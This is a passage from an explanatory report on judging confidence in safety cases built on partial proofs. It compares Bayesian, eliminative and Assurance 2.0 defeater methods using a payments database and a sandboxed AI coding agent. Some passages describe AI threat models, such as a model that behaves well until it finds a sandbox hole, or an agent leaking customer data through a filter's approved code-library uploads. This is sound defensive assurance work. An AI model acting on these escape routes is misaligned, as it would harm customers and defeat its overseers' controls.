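This step wouldn't work with two ordinary failure probabilities, because B's failure on a demand would suggest that the demand was hard, which makes it more likely that A failed too.

Formal verification is relevant to r because a proof covers every demand, as a claim of perfection must. But Littlewood and Rushby don't treat a correct proof as perfection, since the specification may be wrong. They define perfection as freedom from the critical failures people need to avoid, whether or not the specification lists them. An assessor setting r also has to consider whether the proof covers the running code or only the design, whether it includes the sensors and physical surroundings, and whether it establishes full correctness or only that the program won't crash. For example, if an assessor gives B a 10% chance of being imperfect and the proof would catch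 90% of the possible imperfections, applying the likelihood ratio for a successful proof lowers r to about 1.1%.

The multiplication also requires p and r to be known, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make a fault in B more likely too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assuming that the system always fails if such a fault exists. The bound becomes roughly C + p × r. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p and 10⁻² for r as plausible values, which give a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

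Half of that comes from C, which limits what more verification of B can achieve. If a better proof made r a hundred times smaller, the total would fall only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. To reduce it much further, the developers would have to look for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that the product rule leaves the problem of linked beliefs open. Littlewood and Rushby describe another approach, which doesn't require independent beliefs: assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that r is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But with x = 0.15, the earlier bound on the chance of failure on the next demand is still about 0.15.

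A frontier model inside a verified sandbox resembles this arrangement, with the model as channel A and the sandbox as channel B, but the multiplication assumes that A is no more likely to fail when B is imperfect. A model that behaves well until it finds a hole in the sandbox would break that assumption, because its failures would be concentrated in the cases where the sandbox is flawed. The only safe bound would then be r itself, which is one in 100 with the suggested values, instead of one in 100,000. The model's good record in testing would not lower that bound.

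### When a proof and tests support the same claim

A proof and a set of tests can also support the same claim about a system. Engineers call this a two-legged argument, and a British defence standard once suggested using proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. The hope is that if one leg is weak, the other will still support the claim.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined how much the second leg adds. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. Its six quantities are the system's true failure probability, whether the specification is correct, whether verification succeeds, whether the test oracle (which decides if a test has passed) is correct, whether the tests show any failures, and whether the assessor accepts the claim that the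 system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

The network includes several independence assumptions. For example, the test results depend directly only on the system and the oracle, and the correctness of the oracle depends directly only on the correctness of the specification. Littlewood and Wright also assume that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, which they admit is unrealistic. They focus on the best outcome, in which verification succeeds and no test fails, and use twelve adjustable numbers to represent an expert's beliefs in that case.

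In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the remaining doubt by two-thirds. With other beliefs, adding a second leg reduced confidence in the claim, even though that leg's evidence was entirely favourable.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 systems, half are safe. In each half, 450 have a correct specification and 50 have one that is missing a requirement. The engineers base the oracle on the specification, so if the specification is wrong, the oracle passes everything. All 500 safe systems pass the tests, as do the 50 unsafe systems with a wrong specification. The other 450 unsafe systems fail because their oracle is correct. Of the 550 systems that pass, 500 are safe, so an assessor who sees a system pass should be 91% confident that it is safe.

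Now the engineers try to prove that each system meets its specification. The correct specification is hard to meet, and they succeed for only 30% of the safe systems that have it, or 135. The incomplete specification is easier to meet, and they succeed for 90% of the systems that have it, or 45 safe ones and 45 unsafe ones. All 225 of these systems also pass their tests, but only 180 are safe. An assessor who sees both the tests and the proof succeed should be 80% confident that the system is safe, which is less than after the tests alone.

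The proof is still good evidence by itself, since it raises confidence from 50% to 80%. It lowers confidence after the tests because it makes it more likely that the specification is faulty, which would make the tests worthless. Basing the oracle on something other than the specification fixes this. If the oracle is still wrong one time in ten, but independently of the specification, it will catch about 40 of the 45 unsafe systems that the engineers "proved" safe. Confidence after both legs then rises to about 98%.

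Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such a fall in confidence happens when real experts judge real systems. An assessor using a simpler rule for combining evidence could easily miss it. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use tests and formal verification as their example of evidence that supports a claim independently. The simplest version of their rule multiplies the doubts left by the two legs, so confidence of 0.75 from one and 0.5 from the other gives 0.875. Under this rule, a second leg can never lower confidence. For the 91% and 80% in the invented example, the rule gives 98%, which is right for the independent oracle but far too high for the shared specification.

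Safety cases for frontier AI could have the same problem. If a developer writes a definition of harmful behaviour, proves that a filter enforces it, and uses the same definition to grade the model's test answers, both legs of the argument depend on that definition. A group that had not seen the definition could grade the answers separately.

### Where the numbers come from

An assessor has to supply the starting numbers for all these calculations. For a new version of a familiar system, past records may help. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI. To estimate the likelihood ratio for a proof from data, an assessor would need to know how often such proofs have succeeded for AI systems that later turned out to be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues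 expect high confidence to be very hard to reach even in the lowest-level claims of a frontier AI safety case, particularly those about uncertain future events.

People can also trust a guess written to three decimal places over better judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates have also misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Even so, Graydon and Holloway found that many numerical methods can give implausible results, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, so it is worth asking how any figure was calculated.

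Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use fewer guesses. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is below 0.001. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result. The x + y − xy bound is the simplest case, with one stated belief and no test results.

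Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how many more tests this caution requires. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, the software must first pass 4,602 tests. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities which that prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability, the software must pass between about 39,000 and 47,000 tests in the worst case, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If one test fails, the total rises to about 9,200 with the uniform prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with the partial priors.

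The assessor still has to supply the partial beliefs, which can heavily affect the result. With some choices of range, after a single failure no number of later successes will be enough. Salako and Muhammad consider this informative because it shows that the stated beliefs were too weak to support the claim. They also point out that a prior can be conservative for one question but not for another. An assessor interested in the next thousand demands can't simply reuse the worst-case prior for the next one.

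The method also needs a statistical model of the tests, and the usual model treats the results as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative inference to tests that may not be independent. Salako and Muhammad report from related work that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. This matters for AI models because testers often write many variations of the same prompt, and a thousand variations may provide little more evidence than the first few.

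For a partial proof, the hardest number to defend is c, the share of the danger that the proof would catch. Assessors can't derive c by conservative inference, but they can try a range of values. Suppose reviewers agree on a prior of 90% and think c lies between 10% and 50%. The proof then raises their confidence to between 91% and 95%. If the board requires 99%, the proof is not enough at any value in that range, so the reviewers don't need to agree on c. If the board requires 93%, the decision depends on whether c is above or below about a third, and the developer should look for evidence about how much of the danger lies outside the model.

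## Looking for what could defeat the argument: defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Estimating how much of the danger a proof would catch requires finding out where else the danger could lie. The defeater-based method makes that search central to the assessment. The Baconian method also lists defeaters, but its result is a count. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in a 2020 manifesto of the same name, a single unresolved doubt can delay acceptance of the whole case. They compare defeaters to hazards and argue that reviewers should search an argument for defeaters as deliberately as engineers search a system for hazards.

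### Three doubts about one proof

The proof that a payments database never shows a half-finished payment after a power cut relies on a model of the drive. In that model, the drive can lose any combination of the writes made since the last flush.

If a bank finds a half-finished payment in its records after a real power cut, that is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false. If the engineers ran the proof on last month's version of the code, that is an undermining defeater, because the evidence is unreliable. If the drives report a flush as complete while data are still in temporary memory, that is an undercutting defeater. The proof is valid and used the current code, but its result is about a model and may not hold for the drives.

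The bank's discovery means someone has to repair the system. Rerunning the proof on the current code would settle the doubt about the version, but no proof checker can remove the doubt about the model. Only evidence from the drives themselves would settle that. Undercutting defeaters are therefore the main threat to a machine-checked proof.

### Logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a case by asking whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, what could defeat it, and whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. Developers look for defeaters throughout, but Bloomfield and Rushby say in their December 2025 report that nobody should calculate probabilities until the argument has passed the logical assessment and the developers have dealt with its defeaters.

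An argument is sound only if the truth of its subclaims guarantees the truth of the claim above them. This usually requires an extra condition, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. In an invented example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the developer shuts the system down within one more. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the last one ends. Writing this condition down as a side-claim shows reviewers a weak point they might otherwise miss.

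Bloomfield and Rushby insist on such strict steps because a gap in the reasoning can hide a safety flaw. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim.

They also require the case to be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. The developers must have considered and answered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as the developers have identified them and are confident that these doubts would not change the decision. Developers and reviewers can also use indefeasibility to decide when to stop working on the case.

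Assurance 2.0 checks soundness before calculating confidence because a calculation can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a case needs all twenty of its subclaims to be true, and a method averages the confidence in them. If nineteen have 99% and one has 10%, the average is about 95%, although the case will probably fail. Graydon and Holloway built examples of this kind against several published methods. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that no reviewer would accept the 10% subclaim as true, so an Assurance 2.0 case would fail before anyone calculated the average. They think the other methods went wrong by using one calculation to judge both whether an argument holds and how strong it is.

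### From what the engineers proved to what the case needs

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby treat a proof as a calculation that engineers do elsewhere and bring into the case as evidence. The proof may have thousands of steps, but none of them appear in the argument. The proof first supports a claim about "something measured", here that the database code satisfies its specification in the model of the drive. A further step leads to a claim about "something useful", here that customers will never see a half-finished payment after a power cut.

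The step to the useful claim needs side-claims that the model covers the drives in use, that the specification captures what customers need, and that the compiled program behaves like the source code the engineers verified.

Each needs its own evidence. For the drives, engineers might cut the power mid-flush thousands of times and check what survives.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference between the two claims with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the survey missed planes with heavy engine damage because they had not come back, and he advised putting armour where there were no holes. The measurements were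 accurate but the obvious conclusion from them was wrong, and a correct proof about an unfaithful model can mislead people in the same way.

Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 method multiplies confidence in a side-claim by the confidence that the rest of the step provides. If reviewers are 99.9% confident in the proof and 90% confident that the model is faithful, they can be about 89.9% confident in the useful claim.

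### Weighing evidence against the opposite claim

Confidence in a claim can be high even when the evidence added little to it. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with invented numbers, of a program that is 99.5% likely to be correct after passing its tests. Their assumptions imply that it was already 98.5% likely to be correct before testing.

To judge what the evidence adds, they use confirmation measures. One of these, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's code-breaking work during the war. For evidence E and a claim C, it is:

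log [ P(E, if C is true) ÷ P(E, if C is false) ]

With base-ten logarithms, a score of 1 means the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A score of zero means the evidence is irrelevant, and a negative score counts against the claim. In the example, a correct program passes its tests with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. The ratio is about 3, so the score is about 0.47. This is weak evidence, since about a third of incorrect programs would also pass.

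Part of the problem is an unreliable test oracle. If the developers test the program only after reviewers have judged its specification easy to test, the probabilities become 99.45% and 13.33%, and the score rises to 0.87.

A proof that would catch nine-tenths of the danger has a ratio of 10 and a score of 1, while one that would catch one-tenth scores only about 0.05, however rigorous it is. Reviewers can use the idea without exact numbers by asking whether the proof about the database would still have succeeded if customers were going to see half-finished payments. The proof would still have succeeded if the fault were in the drives.

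The evidence has to be strong enough for reviewers to treat the claim as true, but Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold, presumably because it depends on how much harm the system could do. The choice of measure also matters. When evidence raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%, Good's measure gives 0.95. The economist John Maynard Keynes's measure, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, gives 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". A developer should therefore agree on the measure and the threshold with its reviewers before anyone sees the evidence.

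### Raising, refuting and accepting doubts

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a reviewer can attach a doubt, or defeater, to any part of the argument, even if the doubt is as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Other methods are more lenient. In *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in safety cases, a defeater only lowers confidence in a claim, by an amount that depends on how credible the defeater is.

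Suppose a reviewer of the database writes that the drives may report a flush too early. The developers reply that every drive has a backup capacitor with enough power to finish writing. Another reviewer objects that the purchasing department may buy cheaper drives next year. Unless the developers answer this objection to their reply, the original doubt stands. They might prevent the database from starting on an unapproved drive. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the assumptions behind such decisions, so that reviewers know to reopen the question if circumstances change.

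If the doubt turns out to be correct, the developers have to change the system or the argument. Until they do, the safety claim is unsupported, but it may still be true. The drives could report flushes too early and still never lose the writes that matter.

The developers may also accept a doubt as a residual doubt if its risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that risk by how likely the developers are to be wrong in setting the doubt aside and by the worst that could follow. They call a risk significant if it alone exceeds the threshold for concern, and the developers then have to eliminate or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it. Minor risks are manageable if their number and total severity stay below the threshold. Negligible risks stay below it even when there are many of the same kind. For example, a tool that searches code for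 errors may produce warnings that people have to check by hand, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

For a frontier AI system, a doubt about the model behind a proof will rarely be small enough to accept. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model of a sandbox leaves out a real escape route. If it does, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. This doubt alone adds a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit of one in ten million in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The developer would need better evidence about the sandbox or another safeguard in case the sandbox fails.

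### What a probability leaves out

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025, presented at the European safety and reliability conference ESREL) also emphasizes defeaters but objects to relying on probabilities. A probability doesn't show how someone arrived at it. One reviewer may be 90% confident in the model of the drive after thousands of power-cut tests, while another may have guessed the same figure, and nobody can tell the two apart once the 90% enters a calculation.

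Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They say the values mean little on their own, and they use them to compare arguments or parts of one argument. But a comparison can also mislead if one value comes from tests and the other from a guess.

Hafver and colleagues would call a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong. This requires consistent and representative evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation of it, and a trustworthy source and methods. Otherwise, they call the claim "uncertain". They apply this to a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. The tool matched human experts on the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself. Nobody had settled that doubt, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remained uncertain.

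Hafver and colleagues also object that Assurance 2.0 treats side-claims and subclaims alike. They propose that a claim should take the same value as its subclaims if its side-claim is true, and should be uncertain otherwise. This differs from the Assurance 2.0 rule mainly when the side-claim is true and a subclaim is false. The parent claim is then false under their rule, but only unsupported under Assurance 2.0.

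The Assurance 2.0 rule works better for many partial proofs. The model of the drive can raise false alarms, so a half-finished payment in the model doesn't make the safety claim false. That would follow only if the model behaved exactly like the drive.

Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a probability formula, but they warn against using it because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. With 99.9% confidence in the proof and 90% in the model, their formula gives about 95%, while Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication gives about 90%. The results differ because the formula gives the claim a 50% chance of being true if the model is wrong, while the multiplication gives it no credit.

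Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases, and they would not accept an argument while any uncertainty remains in it. Developers may assume anything they can reliably enforce or monitor, such as a rule that the database runs only on approved drives, but many claims about how a frontier model will behave would still be uncertain. If a board had to choose between two imperfect safeguards, the method would accept the argument for neither, and a rough probability might help the board more.

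### Whether a refuted doubt earns extra confidence

On the "deductive" view that Diemert and colleagues describe, refuting a doubt only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the "defeasible reasoning" view, the argument is stronger afterwards because the developers have found a possible problem and ruled it out.

Bloomfield and colleagues take the deductive view in their logical rules. Once the developers have refuted a defeater, reviewers assess the argument as if the defeater had never been raised, though a record of it may help anyone who later has the same worry. But when Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities in the December 2025 report, they measure confidence by how many concerns the evidence has eliminated, which is closer to the defeasible view.

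Much of the disagreement depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose one reviewer is 90% confident in the database, and four percentage points of the remaining doubt concern drives that report flushes as complete too early. If tests rule that out, the reviewer's confidence rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.96, or about 94%. Another reviewer, who has never thought about the drives, starts at 94%, falls to 90% on hearing of the problem and returns to 94% after the tests. Both finish at 94%, but only the first is more confident than at the start.

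Giving credit for every refuted doubt encourages padding. Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that a claim can often be reworded as a defeater. For example, "The drives keep flushed data" becomes "the drives may lose flushed data", and the developers can take credit for refuting it with the same evidence as before. But if refuted doubts earn no credit, a team that has searched hard for problems looks no better than one that hasn't searched at all. Reviewers can avoid both problems by giving credit only for doubts that could realistically have been true and that earlier evidence had not ruled out.

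### Arguing only by elimination

Goodenough and colleagues proposed building a whole safety case by eliminative induction, starting from the claim that the system is unsafe and refuting each reason it might be unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this in Assurance 2.0 but prefer an argument that gives positive reasons why the system is safe.

They warn that negative arguments can easily commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, a customer may see a half-finished payment if the drives lose flushed data. Showing that the drives keep flushed data does not show that no customer will see one, because the database might write its records in the wrong order. The conclusion follows from ruling out each listed cause only if the list is complete.

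They also question whether the people evaluating a system should have to read a record of old disputes. Their colleague Shankar says "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Bloomfield and colleagues admit that people disagree about this, since evaluators may have doubts of their own and want to see whether the developers considered them. Their software can therefore show or hide the refuted defeaters.

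Supporters of eliminative argument can reply that a positive argument also needs a complete list. If it establishes safety by dealing with each hazard, it needs a side-claim that the developers found all the hazards. This reply is fair, so the choice between the two forms depends on which one helps people find more problems.

Supporters of looking for defeaters have some practical evidence. One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first used eliminative induction, it found about 25 problems it had previously missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and another kind of fresh review might have found some of the same problems. But it is still a good reason to require developers to look for defeaters, which they can do while still giving regulators a positive argument.

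### When to stop looking

An indefeasible case requires confidence that no important doubt remains, including doubts nobody has thought of. No known procedure can establish this. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how to record and assess defeaters but leave the systematic search for them to a separate report. They also accept that people may not be fully confident in an indefeasible case, because it may depend on a hazard analysis that nobody can call perfect.

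Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they don't know when to stop looking for defeaters. The search has no guidelines for deciding when it is complete, unlike established methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts known defeaters into seven broad categories, one of which is logical fallacies, and is meant to be extended. Reviewers can use a list like this as a reminder of where to look, but not as evidence that they have looked everywhere.

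Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write a safety case for their own system may reason towards the conclusion they want. They recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws.

Comparing the lists of two separate teams could also give a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 serious defeaters, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find. If both teams have the same training and the same blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.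 A high estimate of missing defeaters is therefore a clear reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that the search is nearly complete.

A proof can complete one part of the search for defeaters, because it rules out every failure of the specified kind within the model. Reviewers can then spend their time on the model, the specification and whatever lies outside both.

For a frontier AI model, even a long search for defeaters may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. Their May 2024 report adds that it may be impossible to find reasons for such confidence after the fact in systems that use AI, because these systems lack the structure and design that could supply them. Another option they mention is to put the AI component inside an architecture that requires very little trust in it.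 A verified sandbox could be part of that architecture. The search would then concentrate on the sandbox, whose design engineers can understand, and on every way the model could cause harm without escaping it.

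## One partial proof assessed in all three ways

This example uses a verified sandbox to compare the three methods. Suppose a company runs an AI coding agent inside a sandbox and wants to claim that the agent cannot send customer data to outsiders. Its reviewers estimate a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, meaning that the agent can send the data out. They know of five faults that would each allow this, and they assume that at most one is present. All numbers in the example, including the weights the reviewers give these faults, are illustrative.

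### Two proofs with the same score

The company has the resources for one proof. Proof A would rule out a memory error in the sandbox, a password in the agent's files and a log server that forwards data. Proof B would rule out the same memory error, a hole in the network filter and a shared folder that outsiders can read. Each proof fails if a fault it covers is present and succeeds otherwise. Of 1,000 such systems, the table includes only those for which the proof succeeds.

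| | Before any proof | After proof A | After proof B | After proof B, with a doubtful abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole in the network filter | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Readable shared folder | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Memory error | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Password in the agent's files | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Log server that forwards data | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No fault | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 920 | 936 |
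| Chance of being unsafe | 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Each proof eliminates three of the five doubts, so both get a Baconian grade of 3\|5. But the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 70/970, or 7.2%, with proof A and to 20/920, or 2.2%, with proof B. It falls further with proof B because that proof removes the two most likely faults.

The strength of the evidence differs in the same way. All the safe systems pass both proofs, while 70% of the unsafe ones pass proof A and 20% pass proof B, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.4 for proof A and 5 for proof B. *Assurance 2.0* also describes a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two pass rates by their sum. It gives 0.18 for proof A and 0.67 for proof B, where 0 means the evidence is irrelevant and 1 is the maximum.

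A later form of eliminative argument can rate the two proofs differently without using probabilities. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues replace the count with grades such as "low", "moderate" and "high", and ask developers to justify each one. In their example of a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests give moderate confidence that the routine has no defects, and adding a formal proof raises this to high. The sandbox reviewers could decide that proof A gives low confidence and proof B moderate. They would still have to judge that the network filter matters most, as they did when they chose the weights.

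### When the abstraction may be wrong

Both proofs are about an abstraction of the sandbox and the operating system beneath it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this abstraction is unfaithful, whether or not the system has a fault, and that the proof would then succeed even if there is a fault.

Of the 1,000 systems, 200 now have an unfaithful abstraction. Of these, 20 are unsafe, and all 20 pass proof B. Among the other 800 systems, 80 are unsafe, and 64 of those fail proof B. That leaves 36 unsafe systems among the 936 that pass, or 3.8%.

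The hole in the network filter, which proof B was supposed to rule out, is now exactly as likely as the password, which proof B doesn't cover. An assessor who adds the abstraction to the list of doubts would change the grade to 3\|6 but still count the hole as eliminated and the password as open.

No further work on proof B itself would lower the 3.8%. A second proof checker would accept the same proof for all 936 systems, including the 36 unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give a general rule for this. When new evidence E₂ arrives after E₁, confidence in a claim C is multiplied by:

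P(E₂, given C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂, given E₁)

New evidence therefore helps most when it would be unlikely given the old evidence alone, but likely if the claim is true. The second checker is certain to approve whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1 and its approval adds no confidence.

Proving something new would reduce the risk. If the company also paid for proof A, using the same abstraction, the two proofs would cover all five faults. An assessor who had not listed the abstraction as a doubt would report 5\|5, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. But the 20 unsafe systems with an unfaithful abstraction would still pass both proofs, so the risk would be 20/920, or 2.2%, and no further proof about this abstraction could reduce it.

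Testing the abstraction against the real operating system can lower the risk without another proof. If the tests cut the chance that the abstraction is wrong from 20% to 5%, the risk after proof B falls to 2.6% (24/924). If they remove the doubt entirely, it falls to 2.2%. The tests might also show that the abstraction is wrong, which would make proof B worthless and return the risk to 10%. Given that the proof has succeeded, the chance that the abstraction is wrong is 21% (200/936).

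### Whether reviewers could accept the case

An Assurance 2.0 case would have a separate subclaim for each fault, such as "the network filter has no hole", and the top-level claim would need all five. Proof B provides no evidence about the password or the log server, so those two subclaims are unsupported. The other three depend on the abstraction, which is still in doubt, so they have no accepted support either, even though the same proof earned 3\|5.

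The company now has to decide which doubt to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that might require the biggest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the doubt is correct + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort

Each term can also have a weight. With equal weights, the numerator is 0.23 for the abstraction (0.214 + 0.017) and 0.021 for the password (0.011 + 0.010). The company should therefore check the abstraction first unless that would take more than about eleven times as much effort as searching for a password.

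This result depends heavily on the weights, which is why Barrett and colleagues recommend trying different ones. If the company counted only the gain in confidence, it should check the abstraction first only if that took less than 1.6 times the effort. But counting only the gain would overlook the main reason to check the abstraction, which is the 21% chance of discovering that the proof is worthless.

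The company could instead ask reviewers to accept the remaining doubts as residual doubts. All the faults lead to the same leak, so reviewers can compare the doubts by probability alone. The abstraction accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the 3.8% risk, and the password and the log server for 1.1 each. If the threshold is 3%, each doubt is small enough to accept by itself, but the three together are not. Showing that there is no password would lower the risk to 2.8%.

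Bloomfield and Rushby ignore accepted residual doubts when they judge whether a case is logically sound, and say developers may also ignore them in the probability calculation. A board that hears only that the case is sound would therefore not learn about the remaining 2.8%. The board also needs to see the list of accepted doubts and the estimate of their combined risk.

### Hawthorne's argument that Bayesian induction is eliminative

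The philosopher James Hawthorne argued in 1993 that Bayesian induction is a form of induction by elimination. If he is right, updating probabilities and counting eliminated doubts are not the rival ways of reasoning they appear to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out the argument.

Take a true hypothesis and a false rival. After new evidence, the rival's probability relative to the true hypothesis changes by a factor equal to:

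P(evidence, if the rival is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the true hypothesis is true)

In strict elimination, the evidence contradicts the rival, so this factor is 0. Bayesian elimination also covers rivals that merely make the evidence unlikely. For example, 72 heads in 100 tosses is only 0.000056 times as likely with a fair coin as with one that lands heads three-quarters of the time. Someone who initially thought the fair coin 100 times more plausible should now think it only about 0.006 times as plausible. More tosses could still reverse this, so the refutation is strong but not absolute. If the factor approaches 0 for every rival, the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1.

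In the sandbox example, the hypothesis that the system is safe has five rivals, one for each fault. If the abstraction is certain to be faithful, proof B multiplies the weight of a hole in the filter by 0, which is Baconian elimination. With the 20% doubt about the abstraction, it multiplies that weight by 0.2. Baconian elimination is therefore the limiting case of Bayesian elimination. Hawthorne's argument also explains why supporters of both methods can agree that repeating a proof adds nothing, since the repetition doesn't count against any remaining rival.

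The two results still differ despite this argument. A Bayesian needs a prior weight for each fault, while the Baconian count uses none, so it can't separate proof A from proof B. Bayesian probabilities must also add up to 1, so when a proof rules out one fault, every remaining possibility becomes more likely. Proof A has nothing to do with the filter, and in a Baconian count the doubt about the filter stays open as before, but the Bayesian probability of a hole in it rises from 5% to 5.2%.

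Hawthorne's argument also doesn't guarantee that more proofs will lead to the truth, because probabilities converge on the true hypothesis only if the evidence can distinguish it from its rivals. Repeated tosses will eventually distinguish a fair coin from a biased one, but rerunning proof B will never reduce the factor of 0.2, because every run would succeed even if the abstraction were unfaithful.

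### When the methods give different advice

An assessor who counts doubts learns how many on the list the evidence has ruled out. A Bayesian assessor learns how likely the system is to be unsafe, if the weights are right. Reviewers who look for defeaters learn whether any known doubt still prevents them from accepting the claim, and which part of the argument it affects. All three methods would favour deployment if a proof covered all five faults and nobody doubted the abstraction or the list, but they give different results when the evidence is incomplete.

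Suppose the board must choose which proof to buy. The Baconian count gives it no reason to prefer either, while the Bayesian calculation clearly favours proof B. Assurance 2.0 reviewers would not accept the case with either proof, but they could also prefer B if they had recorded the severity of each doubt, as *Defeater Cards* recommends.

The Bayesian advice is reliable only if the weights are. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical measures to create an illusion of rigour. A company that already had proof A could claim that the filter and the folder account for only two of the ten percentage points, and the other three faults for eight. Proof A would then appear to reduce the risk to 2.2%, the same as proof B under the original weights. Reviewers should therefore agree on the weights before they know which faults the proof covers.

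The methods can also lead to different decisions about whether to deploy. Suppose the company buys proof B, and the board will accept any risk below 5%. (For a catastrophic harm, the limit would have to be far lower.) The risk is 3.8%, so a board that looks only at the probability would deploy immediately. Under Assurance 2.0, the board would have to wait until the developers had resolved the open doubts or reviewers had accepted them.

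Waiting could be worthwhile. If the company first checked the abstraction and deployed only if it was faithful, the chance of deploying an unsafe system would fall from 3.8% to 1.7% (16/936). The drawbacks are the time the check takes and a 19% chance of holding back a safe system (180/936). A Bayesian who weighed these drawbacks against the harm from a leak might also advise waiting. The disagreement comes partly from reducing the Bayesian analysis to a single number and a limit.

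In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) lists the inability to account for defeaters as a weakness of numerical methods. He developed the Certus language partly to address this weakness. Assessors who use Certus express belief in phrases such as "very high".

### A sixth route that nobody listed

The network filter lets the agent download software from an approved code library. Some libraries also accept uploads, and if this one does, the agent could publish customer data there. Nobody had thought of this, and Proof B would still succeed because the filter would be working as specified.

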